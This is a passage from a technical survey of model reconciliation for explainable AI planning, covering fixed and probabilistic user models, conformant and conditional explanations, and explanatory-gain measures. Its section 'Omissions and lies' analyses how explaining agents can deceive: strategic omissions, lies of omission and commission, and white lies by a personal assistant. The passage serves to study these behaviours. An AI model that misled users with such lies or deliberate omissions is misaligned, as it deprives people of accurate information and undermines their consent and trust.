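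The agent can say only *a*, say both *a* and the rule, or first ask whether the user knows the rule and then say what is needed. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a failed explanation, 0.1 for each statement, and 0.05 for the question. The question has to be neutral, because "Did you know that *a* implies *b*?" would reveal the rule for a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

Saying only *a* costs 0.1 and fails if the user lacks the rule, so its expected cost is

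0.1 + *p*.

Saying both always works and costs 0.2. If the agent asks first, it pays for the question, then makes one statement to a user who knows the rule and two to a user who doesn't:

0.05 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 + *p* × 0.2 = 0.15 + 0.1*p*.

| Probability that the user lacks the rule (*p*) | Say only *a* | Say both | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | say only *a* |
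| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 | ask first |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | say both |

Setting the formulas equal shows where the best choice changes. It is best to say only *a* when *p* is below 1/18 (about 0.056), to ask when *p* is between 1/18 and 0.5, and to say both when *p* is above 0.5.

Suppose the agent has a fixed model and assumes whichever kind of user is more likely. At *p* = 0.05 it assumes the user knows the rule, so it says only *a*. At *p* = 0.9 it assumes the user lacks the rule, so it says both. Each choice is the best available, so the fixed model does no harm here.

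At *p* = 0.4 the agent again assumes that the user knows the rule and says only *a*, at an expected cost of 0.50, when asking would have cost 0.19. Because its model rules out failure, the agent still calculates a cost of 0.10, as it did at *p* = 0.05. A fixed model does no harm when it leads to the best action anyway, but an agent using one cannot tell when it doesn't. The loss is largest just below *p* = 0.5, where the agent's guess is barely more likely than the alternative.

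Most of the reduction in penalty at *p* = 0.4 doesn't require probabilities, though. An agent with a pessimistic fixed model, which always assumes that the user lacks the rule, would say both. Its penalty would be 0.20, only 0.01 more than for asking, and would never be more than 0.1 above that of the best option, whatever *p* is. Asking would also never be the best option if the question itself carried a penalty above 0.09.

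The pessimistic model does well here because repeating a known rule carries little penalty. Suppose that telling people a rule they already know adds a penalty of 0.5, perhaps because they stop taking the agent seriously, as the results of Ross and colleagues suggest they might. The penalty for saying both is then 0.2 + 0.5(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.4 this is 0.50, the same as for saying only *a*, while the penalty for asking is still 0.19. The penalty for saying everything also grows with the number of possible gaps. This comparison matters for the methods that replace the fixed model, because saying both is a simple example of a conformant explanation (one that works for every possible user) and asking first is a simple example of a conditional one.

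### Two reasons for giving up fixed models

Vasileiou and colleagues argue for moving to probabilistic human models because a deterministic approximation of the user's beliefs is more likely to be inaccurate, so it may lead to incorrect or meaningless explanations. Their second reason is that people probably hold beliefs with different degrees of certainty.

Their experiments test neither claim. To simulate users, they randomly deleted or altered parts of the agent's knowledge base and gave the statements random weights. They measured the algorithms' running time and the length of the explanations, but didn't show the explanations to people.

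The claim about accuracy is plausible. If the sixteen human models in the rescue example are equally likely, a robot that commits to one of them is wrong fifteen times out of sixteen. But a probability distribution can also be badly wrong, so comparing it with a fixed model requires a measure of error.

One common measure of error is the squared difference between the agent's probability that a user lacks the rule and the truth, which is 1 if the user lacks it and 0 if not. Suppose that 40% of users lack the rule. An agent with a fixed model, certain that every user knows the rule, has an average error of 0.40. An agent that gives the correct probability of 0.4 has an average error of 0.24, but one that gives 0.9 has an average error of 0.49, which is worse than the fixed model's. Any probability between 0 and 0.8 beats the fixed model here, so the agent's estimate doesn't need to be very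 accurate to be an improvement.

A more accurate human model does not always produce a better explanation. Depending on the costs, it may leave what the agent says unchanged or make it worse. An agent that puts the probability that the user lacks the rule at 0.9 will say both *a* and the rule, at a cost of 0.20. The fixed model has a smaller average error, but it leads the agent to say only *a*, at an expected cost of 0.50. And if only 5% of users lack the rule, an agent that knows this says the same thing as the fixed-model agent.

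The claim that people hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence is probably right, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues, who make the same claim, asked participants to rate their confidence in each argument on a five-point scale from 0.1 to 0.9. Because the scale didn't include 0 or 1, participants couldn't report certainty, so we can't tell from their ratings how often people are certain.

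The first experiment by Ross and colleagues gives better evidence. After talking to a chatbot that tried to correct them, participants believed their strongest misconception less, and the effect lasted at least ten days. Their ratings moved toward the middle of the scale rather than into disagreement. A fixed model has to record such a belief as either retracted or still held, and neither would be right for many of these people. An average near the middle could also come from some people changing their minds completely and others not at all, so individual ratings would be more informative.

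Even so, degrees of belief do not by themselves require uncertainty about the user. If the robot already knows how confident the commander is, one exact human model that records that confidence is enough. Degrees of belief are a reason to avoid yes-or-no records, and the separate reason to avoid treating any record as certain is that the human model is only approximate.

### Omissions and lies

An agent that knows exactly what its user believes still has to choose what to leave out of an explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes a supervisor who asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and wonders why the robot is taking such a long route. The robot replies that there is rubble in two places, which is a minimally complete explanation.

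Later the supervisor discovers that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't go through the gap. The robot then has to explain that the way to the gap is also blocked, which it had left out because the supervisor didn't know about the gap. A minimally monotonic explanation would have avoided this problem and, in this case, would have been no longer than the one the robot first gave.

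The robot said nothing false, but it knowingly left the supervisor with a mistaken map. According to Chakraborti and Kambhampati, this kind of omission is the only deceptive behaviour in model reconciliation that a developer doesn't have to program deliberately, because it results from looking for the shortest explanation.

The agent can lie outright only if its developer drops the rule that every edit must agree with the agent's own model. In the same example, the robot could say that there is no door between it and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Both statements are false, but either would justify the route with one edit instead of two. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call denying the door a "lie of omission", because it removes something from the agent's model, and inventing the rubble a "lie of commission". In ordinary speech both are lies, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge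 that the same claim can be either kind depending on how the model is written. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives a more everyday example, a personal assistant that knows its user well and tells white lies to make them eat healthily.

Lies can make explanations shorter, but they are harder to search for. An honest agent only has to consider combinations of the differences between the two models, while a lying agent can consider combinations of everything in both. If each model has ten statements and they share eight, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations for the honest agent and 2²⁰, or about a million, for the lying agent.

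Some people accept such lies, at least in hypothetical scenarios. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine being in a search-and-rescue team in which one member gives another a false but shorter explanation of a route. About 60% approved when a person was lying to a robot. Most of the approval disappeared once participants learned that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Participants were also given a justification for the lie, since they were told that it served its purpose more effectively.

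Medicine has a stricter standard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon lost because he had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. The test for a minimally complete explanation is nearly the opposite, since it leaves out any fact that would not change the user's view of the plan. Leaving out such facts seems acceptable for a robot's route, but less so for a decision that needs the user's consent.

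Uncertainty about the user makes omissions harder to judge. In the worked example, an agent that says only *a* when *p* = 0.05 is being reasonably brief. Saying only *a* when *p* = 0.4 looks closer to negligence, because by the agent's own estimate there is a 40% chance of leaving the user without a step they need. No obvious value of *p* separates brevity from negligence. A fixed model avoids this problem by leaving out the uncertainty, so if a developer gives the agent an optimistic fixed model of its users, every harmful omission will look like an honest mistake.

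Asking questions reduces the uncertainty but can make an omission more deliberate. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If the commander knows, the robot's plan already looks best to them, so the robot explains nothing more, even if the commander is wrong about other things. They note that this uses gaps in a person's knowledge to shorten the explanation, and that some might see it as lying by omission, though people are also selective when they explain things to each other.

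The rule against false edits also covers only claims about the task. When a robot says "Your map shows the passage as closed," it is making a claim about the commander, which is false if the robot's human model is wrong. If the robot is only 70% sure, it can say, "If your map shows the passage as closed, it's out of date." That is true whatever the map shows, and it doesn't accuse the commander of a mistake they may not have made.

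## Explanations that hold for every model the user may have

An agent that doesn't know what its user believes can look for a single explanation that works whatever the user believes. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) showed how to find one when the agent can at least list what it is unsure about. They borrowed the ideas of conformant and conditional plans from planning under uncertainty. A conformant plan reaches its goal from every possible starting situation without checking anything. A conditional plan checks something along the way and branches on the result.

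### Listing what the agent is unsure of

The agent records its uncertainty about the user's beliefs in an annotated model, which contains known conditions and possible conditions. A condition is any element of a planning model, such as a fact about the starting situation or something an action requires. The agent is sure that the user's model contains the known conditions, and each possible condition *f* has a probability p(*f*) of being in it.

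We get one exact human model by choosing whether to include or leave out each possible condition. With *k* possible conditions, there are 2ᵏ such models, which together form the completion set.

Take the Fetch robot again, which has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of three facts the user knows:

- the arm rule (moving requires a tucked arm)
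- the torso rule (moving requires a lowered torso)
- the tuck effect (tucking also lowers the torso)

The completion set then has 2³ = 8 models. The likelihood of a model *m* is

L(*m*) = ∏ p(*f*) over the possible conditions in *m* × ∏ (1 − p(*f*)) over those not in *m*.

If the user knows each fact with probability 0.1, the likelihood of the model in which they know only the arm rule is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the user's beliefs are independent, which is doubtful here because someone who has read the manual probably knows both rules.

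The robustness of an explanation E is the total likelihood of the models in which it works, meaning that the robot's plan π is optimal once the user has accepted E:

Rob(E) = ∑ L(*m*) over all *m* with C(π, *m* + E) = C*(*m* + E).

A conformant explanation is one with a robustness of 1. Applying this to the Fetch example gives the following values:

| What the robot tells the user | Robustness if each fact is known with probability 0.5 | Robustness if each fact is known with probability 0.1 |
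|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| arm rule | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| torso rule | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| tuck effect | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| arm rule and torso rule | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| arm rule and tuck effect | 1 | 1 |
| torso rule and tuck effect | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of the single statements changes with the probabilities, but the two conformant explanations stay at 1. As long as the agent is unsure of each condition, the exact probabilities don't affect whether an explanation is conformant.

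These two explanations are also the minimally monotonic ones from the earlier Fetch example, which still hold if the user later learns more. They match because, when the agent is unsure about every difference between the two models, an explanation that works whatever the user already knows also works whatever the user later learns, and vice versa.

### One explanation for sixteen commanders

In the rescue scene, the robot has to travel from point P1 to point P5 to collect data. The commander wrongly thinks that two paths, P1–P9 and P4–P5, are unusable, and doesn't know that the robot can't use its hands. The robot is unsure only about what the commander believes on four matters (each of the two paths, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether clearing rubble takes hands), so there are sixteen possible human models.

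The robot's conformant explanation has three statements:

1. The robot can't use its hands.
2. Clearing a passage requires hands.
3. The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

The first two are needed together, because a commander who accepted only one of them could still expect the robot to dig its way through. But this commander already knew the second, so it is superfluous for them. By the paper's description, the third is superfluous too, since the commander already thinks that path is unusable, though Sreedharan and colleagues count only the second as superfluous.

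### Testing two models instead of all of them

Checking an explanation against every model soon becomes impractical, since ten uncertain conditions give 1,024 models. Sreedharan and colleagues show that checking two models is enough.

The easiest model resolves every uncertainty in favour of reaching the goal. Actions have all their possible helpful effects and none of their possible requirements or harmful effects, every possible starting fact is true, and the goal has as few conditions as possible. The hardest model resolves every uncertainty the other way. If the robot's plan is optimal in the easiest model and works in the hardest, it is optimal in every model in the set.

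This works because actions in these planning models can require a fact to be true but never require one to be false, so extra facts never prevent an action. Any plan that works in some model of the set therefore also works in the easiest one, including any that has a lower cost than the robot's plan. A plan that works in the hardest model also works in all the others. The argument holds only if each action has the same cost in every model, so it doesn't cover users who are wrong about costs.

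In the easiest model in the Fetch example, the user knows the tuck effect but neither rule, so the robot's plan looks one step too long. In the hardest model, the user knows both rules but not the tuck effect, so the plan seems to fail. If the robot explains the arm rule and the tuck effect, the plan becomes the best one in the easiest model and works in the hardest, so the robot doesn't have to check the other six models.

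The search is a slightly modified version of the search for minimally complete explanations. It starts from the two extreme models, makes the same edit to both at each step, and stops when the plan passes both tests. The second test adds little work, because the program only has to run through the plan once to see whether it succeeds.

An agent could instead find the shortest explanation for each model separately, but the results may conflict. Suppose the agent knows that the user knows neither rule, and is unsure only whether the user knows the tuck effect. For a user who doesn't know the effect, the shortest explanation is the arm rule. For a user who does, either rule will do, so a separate search may return the torso rule. But telling the first user the torso rule, alone or with the arm rule, makes the plan look impossible. A joint search returns the arm rule, which works for both users.

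Sreedharan and colleagues compared the running times of the two approaches:

| Models in the completion set | Separate searches (seconds) | Joint search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

With sixteen models, the joint search took less than a third of the time the separate searches took. This comparison understates the joint search's advantage, because the separate searches produce sixteen explanations that may disagree, and the agent would still have to find one that works for every model. However, the joint search's time rose 26-fold while the number of models rose eightfold, presumably because each uncertain condition is one more thing the agent could mention.

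### Asking before explaining

The simplest way to avoid telling users what they already know is to penalize statements about uncertain conditions in the search, so that the agent favors correcting things it is sure the user has wrong. If those corrections are enough to explain the plan, the explanation contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, the agent can ask the user about the uncertain conditions.

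A conditional explanation is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's next move for each state of its knowledge about the user. At each move, the agent either makes a statement or asks about one uncertain condition. The user's answer settles that condition and halves the completion set.

In the Fetch example with eight models, the robot could ask, "Does the torso have to be down before I move?" If the user says yes, the robot explains that tucking lowers the torso. If the user says no, it explains that the arm has to be tucked. Either way, the robot asks one question and makes one statement instead of making the two statements in the conformant explanation. This reduces the penalty from 0.20 to 0.15 on the scale used earlier for telling and asking.

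To find such policies, Sreedharan and colleagues use AO*, a search method for problems in which some steps are the agent's choice and others depend on an answer it can't control. To evaluate a question, standard AO* adds up the steps that could follow each answer. Suppose the robot needs no statements if the commander answers yes and three if the answer is no, while the conformant explanation also has three. If each question or statement counts as 1, asking totals 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, compared with 3 for the conformant explanation. The robot therefore never asks, even though a yes would end the conversation at once.

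Their version therefore discounts the more expensive branch by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The cost of a question becomes

1 + (cheaper branch) + γ × (more expensive branch).

With γ = 0.4, the value used in their experiments, the cost of asking is 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, so the robot asks. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) add that the search is not guaranteed to find the best policy when γ is below 1.

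The discount is the same for every question, no matter how likely the answer that leads to more messages is. A probability would work better. If nine in ten commanders would say no, asking takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 messages, which is more than telling takes, but the search still selects asking. The annotated model contains the probabilities that would prevent this mistake, but the search doesn't use them.

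Both methods can be slow, so the 2018 paper adds an anytime version, which finds a usable explanation quickly and can improve it if time allows. The agent guesses which uncertain conditions the user's model contains and builds an explanation on those guesses. Once the explanation would make the plan look optimal, the agent asks the user whether the guesses were right. If they were, it keeps the explanation; if not, it uses the answers to rule out part of the search and continues searching.

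All of these questions assume that a user can say whether some condition belongs to an action, which comes more naturally to a programmer than to a rescue commander. In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) instead have the robot give the user a small planning task, such as getting the Fetch robot from room A to room B. An answer of "tuck, then move" is ambiguous, because tucking satisfies both the arm rule and the torso rule. The robot can separate the two rules by saying that the torso is already down and asking whether it can drive straight to room B. A user who says no must think that the arm has to be tucked.

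In tests on four planning domains, Grover and colleagues' method needed an average of about 3.7 questions for four uncertain conditions and 7.4 for eight. Eight conditions give 256 possible models, so 7.4 questions is few for identifying one of them, but it is a lot to ask of someone running a rescue. The method tries to identify the user's model exactly, whereas a conditional explanation can stop as soon as the robot's plan makes sense to the user. The researchers simulated the answers in these tests, using a model they had placed in the set of possible models.

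### Length, questions and computing time

The 2018 experiments used five problems in each of the three planning domains from the earlier work. For each problem, Sreedharan and colleagues removed five random elements from the agent's model to create the user's true model. They then moved random elements onto the list of possible conditions to create the agent's uncertain version of the user's model. A program answered the agent's questions by looking up the answers in the true model.

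Adding up the five problems in each domain gives these totals:

| Domain | Conformant: statements | Conditional: questions + statements | Anytime: questions + statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 18 | 8 + 16 | 12 + 13 |
| Logistics | 24 | 13 + 23 | 17 + 12 |
| Rover | 14 | 4 + 10 | 11 + 16 |
| All | 56 | 25 + 49 | 40 + 41 |

The computing times per problem, in seconds, were:

| Domain | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
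|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 2–135 | 9–151 | 2–25 |
| Logistics | 55–246 | 73–298 | 18–26 |
| Rover | 4–103 | 9–253 | 3–20 |

Conditional explanations reduced the number of statements from 56 to 49, but the agent also asked 25 questions. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that conditional explanations are shorter whenever possible, which is true if only statements are counted. With the earlier penalties of 0.1 per statement and 0.05 per question, the total penalty would have been 5.60 without questions and 6.15 with them. Asking would still be worthwhile if hearing facts they already knew annoyed users enough.

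The same figures suggest that conformant explanations contain fewer superfluous statements than the paper implies. The paper counts every statement about an uncertain condition as superfluous, which makes 25 of the 56. But an agent can be unsure whether a user knows something that the user in fact doesn't know. If users had already known all 25, questions should have removed most of them, but they removed only seven statements.

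On two of the Rover problems, the conditional search found an explanation with one statement and no questions, while the conformant search found one with two statements. This is odd because an explanation that needs no questions is also conformant. Either the conformant search missed the shorter explanation or one of the figures is wrong.

In 2021 the group ran a larger version with ten problems per domain and exactly three uncertain conditions in each problem. The conditional explanation had more questions and statements combined than the conformant explanation had statements on 19 of the 30 problems, and fewer on only four. The slowest conformant and conditional searches took almost half an hour. The anytime search always produced its first explanation within 30 seconds, so it was the only one of the three that was reliably fast enough for a commander to wait for.

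The design favours all three methods because the researchers built the uncertain model around the true one. The true model was therefore always in the completion set, and a conformant explanation could not fail. It could fail for a user with a belief that the agent never listed. The simulated users also understood every question and reported their beliefs perfectly. Counting questions doesn't measure how hard they are to answer.

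Sreedharan and colleagues also made all the possible conditions equally likely. This probably had no effect on the lengths in the table, since none of the three searches uses the probabilities to choose an explanation. But it means the experiments didn't test robustness values below 1, so they don't show how many statements an agent would save by accepting, say, a 5% risk that its explanation fails.

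### Explaining to several people at once

A group of users with different beliefs poses almost the same problem as one user with unknown beliefs. In an earlier paper on this case, *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati merge the users' models into one annotated model. They mark conditions that appear in every user's model as known and those that appear in only some as possible. The agent then searches for a conformant explanation as before.

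In their example the robot has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building before it goes to P5. The commander outside wrongly thinks that the path P1–P9 is clear and that P2–P3 is closed. The teammate makes both mistakes and also thinks that P4–P5 is blocked. The commander expects the robot to fetch the tools at P10. The teammate expects to meet it at P9 and then see it take a long detour. The robot actually plans to meet the teammate at P4.

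One message with three corrections makes this plan the best on both maps. Only the teammate needs the correction about P4–P5, so the commander hears something they already know, but both people get the same account of what the robot is doing. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations computed separately for each person may be inconsistent, which could cause confusion and a loss of trust. In their 2018 paper, they add that this is a particular risk because human teams rely on shared mental models. They leave open whether the robot should give everyone the same explanation or tailor one to each person, since that depends on the team. The robot could tailor its explanations here because it knows who holds which beliefs.

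Merging can also produce models that nobody has. In this example, the easiest model lists the path P4–P5 as both clear and collapsed. Sreedharan and colleagues note that such contradictions can arise and expect the edits to remove them, but the extra models can still make an explanation longer. Suppose one Fetch user knows only the arm rule and another knows the torso rule and the tuck effect. The robot's plan already looks optimal to both, so neither needs an explanation. But their models differ on all three facts, so the merged model has a completion set of eight models, six of which belong to neither user. The robot would make two statements just to satisfy those six. With a handful of known users, the robot could avoid this by checking each person's model directly.

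### What coverage saves and what it costs

The main advantage of a conformant explanation is that the agent doesn't need to know how common each user belief is, which is hard to find out for a new robot or a new kind of user. The agent needs only a list of the beliefs it is unsure about, which a developer may be able to write down from the task. A conformant explanation also needs no reply, so it suits a written notice, a recorded briefing or a commander who is too busy to answer questions. Such an explanation always exists, because in the worst case the agent can report every difference between the models.

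The more the agent puts on the list, the closer it comes to that worst case. Sreedharan and colleagues admit in the earlier paper that more uncertainty, or a larger audience, calls for a much longer explanation. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues consider an agent that knows nothing about its user and starts from an annotated model covering every human model it can express. They think its explanations are unlikely to be concise. A developer who adds doubtful beliefs to the list therefore makes the explanation safer but longer, and the experiments by Ross and colleagues suggest that people find explanations pitched below their level less convincing.

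The definition also gives a belief held by one user in a thousand the same weight as one held by half of them. In the Fetch example where the user knows each fact with probability 0.1, the arm rule alone is enough for 91% of users. The robot adds the tuck effect for the other 9%, who know the torso rule but not that tucking lowers the torso. If the robot has good reason to trust those probabilities, it could leave out the second statement and deal with the occasional puzzled user. If the true probability is 0.5, the arm rule alone is not enough for one user in four.

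## Weighting possible beliefs by probability

A conformant explanation gives a rare belief as much influence as a common one. An agent can avoid this by weighting the beliefs its user may have, as Vasileiou and colleagues proposed in 2024 for the logical version of model reconciliation. They keep the agent model as an ordinary knowledge base but make the human model a belief base, whose weights give every possible world a probability.

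### From weights to probabilities

To find the probability of a world ω, the agent adds up the weights of all the statements that are true in it, takes the exponential, and divides by Z, the total of these exponentials over all worlds:

P(ω) = exp(sum of the weights of the statements true in ω) / Z.

A world that violates one of the user's statements is therefore less probable, but still possible.

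The paper's main example fits the rescue scene if *a* stands for "the east passage is open", *b* for "the robot should go east", and *c* for "the ceiling above the passage has fallen". The robot's knowledge base is {a, ¬a ∨ b, c}. The commander's belief base is {(c, 2), (¬c ∨ ¬a, 2)}, so the commander thinks that the ceiling has fallen and that, if it has, the passage isn't open. The explanandum is *b*.

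There are eight worlds. The commander's belief base doesn't mention *b*, so the worlds come in pairs that differ only in whether *b* is true:

| Passage open (*a*) | Ceiling fallen (*c*) | Sum of weights | Exponential | Probability of each world in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 7.39 | 0.048 |
| yes | no | 2 | 7.39 | 0.048 |
| no | yes | 4 | 54.60 | 0.356 |
| no | no | 2 | 7.39 | 0.048 |

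Adding up the probabilities of the relevant worlds gives a probability of 0.81 that the ceiling has fallen, 0.90 that a fallen ceiling means a closed passage, 0.19 that the passage is open, and 0.50 that the robot should go east.

The commander's two statements have the same weight but different probabilities. If each were the only statement in the belief base, the first would have a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.96, because the second is true in more worlds. When both are in the belief base, each lowers the other's probability, and changing one weight changes both probabilities. A developer therefore can't set a statement's probability just by choosing its weight. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest deciding how probable each statement should be and then fitting all the weights at the same time.

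The probability of *b* is 0.50 only because the belief base doesn't mention *b*. A commander who has never considered going east gets the same number as one who has thought about it and is undecided.

The fixed human model is a limiting case of the probabilistic one. As both weights increase from 2 to 4 to 10, the probability of each world in the third row rises from 0.356 to 0.474 to 0.4999. In the limit, only those two worlds have nonzero probability, and they are exactly the worlds that the ordinary knowledge base {c, ¬c ∨ ¬a} allows. A statement then has probability 1 if the knowledge base entails it, and a lower probability otherwise. The same holds for any consistent belief base whose weights are equal and grow without bound.

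The framework assumes that the agent has the belief base in advance. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that reports the state of a task to whoever takes it over. The system avoids modelling that person's beliefs because the model would be an "unverifiable estimate".

### What counts as an explanation

A probabilistic model reconciling explanation is again a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, with statements for the user to add and statements for the user to give up. With P as the user's distribution and φ as the explanandum, it has to meet two conditions:

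P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ)

P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) > P(ε⁺)

The bar means "given that". The added statements must make the explanandum more probable, and rejecting the user's conflicting belief must make the added statements more probable. If there is no conflict, only the first condition applies.

In the example, ε⁺ is {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which is true only when *a* and *b* are both true. The commander gives it a probability of 0.096. Once the commander accepts it, the probability of *b* rises from 0.5 to 1. The conflicting belief is ¬c ∨ ¬a. If that belief is false, the ceiling has fallen but the passage is open. Only *b* is then undecided, so the probability of ε⁺ rises to 0.5.

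At one point, both the 2024 version and the journal version of the paper give the second added statement as ¬a ∨ c. This must be a misprint for ¬a ∨ b, because the value for the printed pair also starts at 0.096 but would rise to 1, not to the 0.5 that the paper reports.

Any increase in the probability of *b*, however small, meets the first condition. If the robot says only "if the passage is open, I should go east", the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The statement therefore counts as an explanation, even though the commander still thinks the passage is closed.

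Under the second condition, the commander in the probabilistic version must regard a statement they give up as false. In the deterministic version, the commander simply drops it. Dropping ¬c ∨ ¬a here would leave {(c, 2)}, and the probability of ε⁺ would be 0.25. The probability is 0.5 in the probabilistic version because regarding ¬c ∨ ¬a as false already means accepting that the passage is open.

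The definition also allows a retraction that the robot would consider wrong. Rejecting *c* would raise the probability of ε⁺ to 0.25, so the robot could ask the commander to stop believing that the ceiling has fallen, even though they both believe it. This breaks the original rule that every edit must agree with the agent model. The algorithm that computes the explanations never retracts a statement that both sides share, so the definition should probably have excluded such retractions too.

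The 2024 version of the paper says that the earlier work on conformant explanations didn't quantify uncertainty. This claim overlooks robustness, the probability that an explanation works for the user. The new conditions instead measure how much an explanation changes a single weighted model of the user. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 could mean that every user becomes fairly confident, or that the explanation fully convinces 60% of users and does nothing for the rest. An agent needs to know which of these happened to decide whether to add another sentence to the explanation.

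### What the measures reward

Explanatory gain scores an explanation by how much it raises the two probabilities:

G = log₂ [P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂ [P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)].

Each doubling of a probability adds 1. In the example, the first term is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 and the second is log₂(0.5/0.096) = 2.38, for a total of 3.38. The paper reports 3.47 because it rounds 0.096 down to 0.09 before dividing.

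Most of the score comes from the second term, which grows as the added statements become less believable to the user. If both of the commander's statements have weight *w*, the gain simplifies to log₂(eʷ + 3):

| Weight of each belief | Probability of the added statements | Explanatory gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 5.85 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 14.43 |

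The robot's message is the same in every row, and it scores higher only because the commander is surer that it is wrong. As the weights grow, the belief base turns into a fixed model, but the score doesn't settle on any value because the gain has no upper limit.

This makes some sense as a measure of how much would change if the commander accepted everything, but it is a poor guide to what the robot should say. Suppose the robot also believes *d*, "a survivor is calling from the east side", and "if a survivor is calling from there, the robot should go east". The commander has no view on either statement. Like the argument about the ceiling, telling the commander about the survivor takes two statements and makes *b* certain, but it contradicts nothing the commander believes. Its gain is 1, compared with 3.38 for the ceiling argument. Vasileiou and colleagues say they want to minimize conflict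 with the user's beliefs, but here their measure gives a higher score to the argument that causes conflict.

Explanatory power adds a term for how probable the statements themselves are:

EP = G + γ (P(ε⁺) + P(ε⁻)),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the argument about the ceiling scores 3.88 (3.96 in the paper, because of the rounding) and the one about the survivor scores 1.13. The P(ε⁺) part favours statements that the user already finds plausible, which seems right. The P(ε⁻) part gives a bonus for retracting beliefs that the user holds firmly, and the paper offers no separate reason for it. A firmly held false belief may be the one most worth correcting, but it is probably also the hardest to give up, and neither measure counts that difficulty.

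Vasileiou and colleagues adapted explanatory power from the statistician I. J. Good, whose formula for a one-part explanation adds γ log P(ε) where theirs adds γ P(ε). The difference matters because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. Before introducing retractions, the paper compares two messages for the same commander at γ = 0.5:

| Message | Score in the paper's form | Score in Good's form |
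|---|---|---|
| the passage is open, and if it is open the robot should go east | 1.05 | −0.69 |
| if the passage is open, the robot should go east | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Good's form reverses the ranking by penalizing the full argument for being hard to believe, but the message it ranks first barely changes the commander's mind. When γ is below about 0.26, Good's form also ranks the full argument first, so the choice of constant can matter as much as the choice of formula.

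Probabilities could also be subtracted instead of divided. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, note that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defined explanatory power as a difference, but they consider a ratio more natural. With differences, the argument about the ceiling would score 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90 and the one about the survivor would score 0.5. The argument about the ceiling could never score above 1, however stubborn the commander was. The measure would still favour the conflict, but by a limited amount.

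The journal version adds an example in which an office robot avoids a short corridor because it is probably crowded, while a supervisor thinks the corridor is clear. The explanation raises the supervisor's probability for the robot's choice from 0.4 to 0.7. Rejecting the mistaken belief raises the probability of the added statements from 0.15 to 1. The paper gives a gain of 3.04, but its probabilities give 0.81 + 2.74 = 3.54. More than three quarters of the 3.54 comes from rejecting the mistaken belief, although the supervisor asked about the robot's choice.

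### Searching the most probable worlds

Finding the explanation with the greatest explanatory power would mean listing every candidate and computing its probability, which is too slow for large knowledge bases. The algorithm of Vasileiou and colleagues doesn't attempt this. It uses the weights to discard some of the agent's statements, then runs the deterministic hitting-set algorithm on the rest:

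1. Give each agent statement that the user doesn't share a weight equal to the sum of all the user's weights.
2. Find the *k* most probable worlds in which the explanandum is true.
3. Keep the agent's statements that are true in all *k* worlds, along with any that the user shares.
4. If these entail the explanandum, search them for the smallest explanation. Otherwise, lower *k* by one and return to step 3.

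The heavy weights in step 1 ensure that the top world satisfies the agent's own statements, so the search always succeeds by the time *k* reaches 1.

In the example with the survivor, the commander's weights add up to 4, so each of the robot's four unshared statements gets a weight of 4. These are the top worlds in which the robot should go east:

| Passage open | Ceiling fallen | Survivor calling | Sum of weights |
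|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 18 |
| yes | no | yes | 18 |
| no | yes | yes | 16 |

Three more worlds tie at 14. With *k* = 3, the algorithm eliminates "the passage is open" because it is false in the third world, but keeps "a survivor is calling". The explanation is therefore that a survivor is calling, and the commander doesn't have to retract anything. Starting with all eight worlds in which *b* is true gives the same explanation. With *k* = 1 or 2, both arguments remain and are equally short, so the algorithm could return either.

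Explanatory gain therefore favours the argument about the ceiling, while the algorithm, which searches over several probable worlds, favours one that the commander can accept more easily. The algorithm's criterion seems better. The algorithm also guarantees that the explanation is at least as probable for the user as the *k* worlds combined, because the explanation is true in all of them. However, it may discard a shorter explanation.

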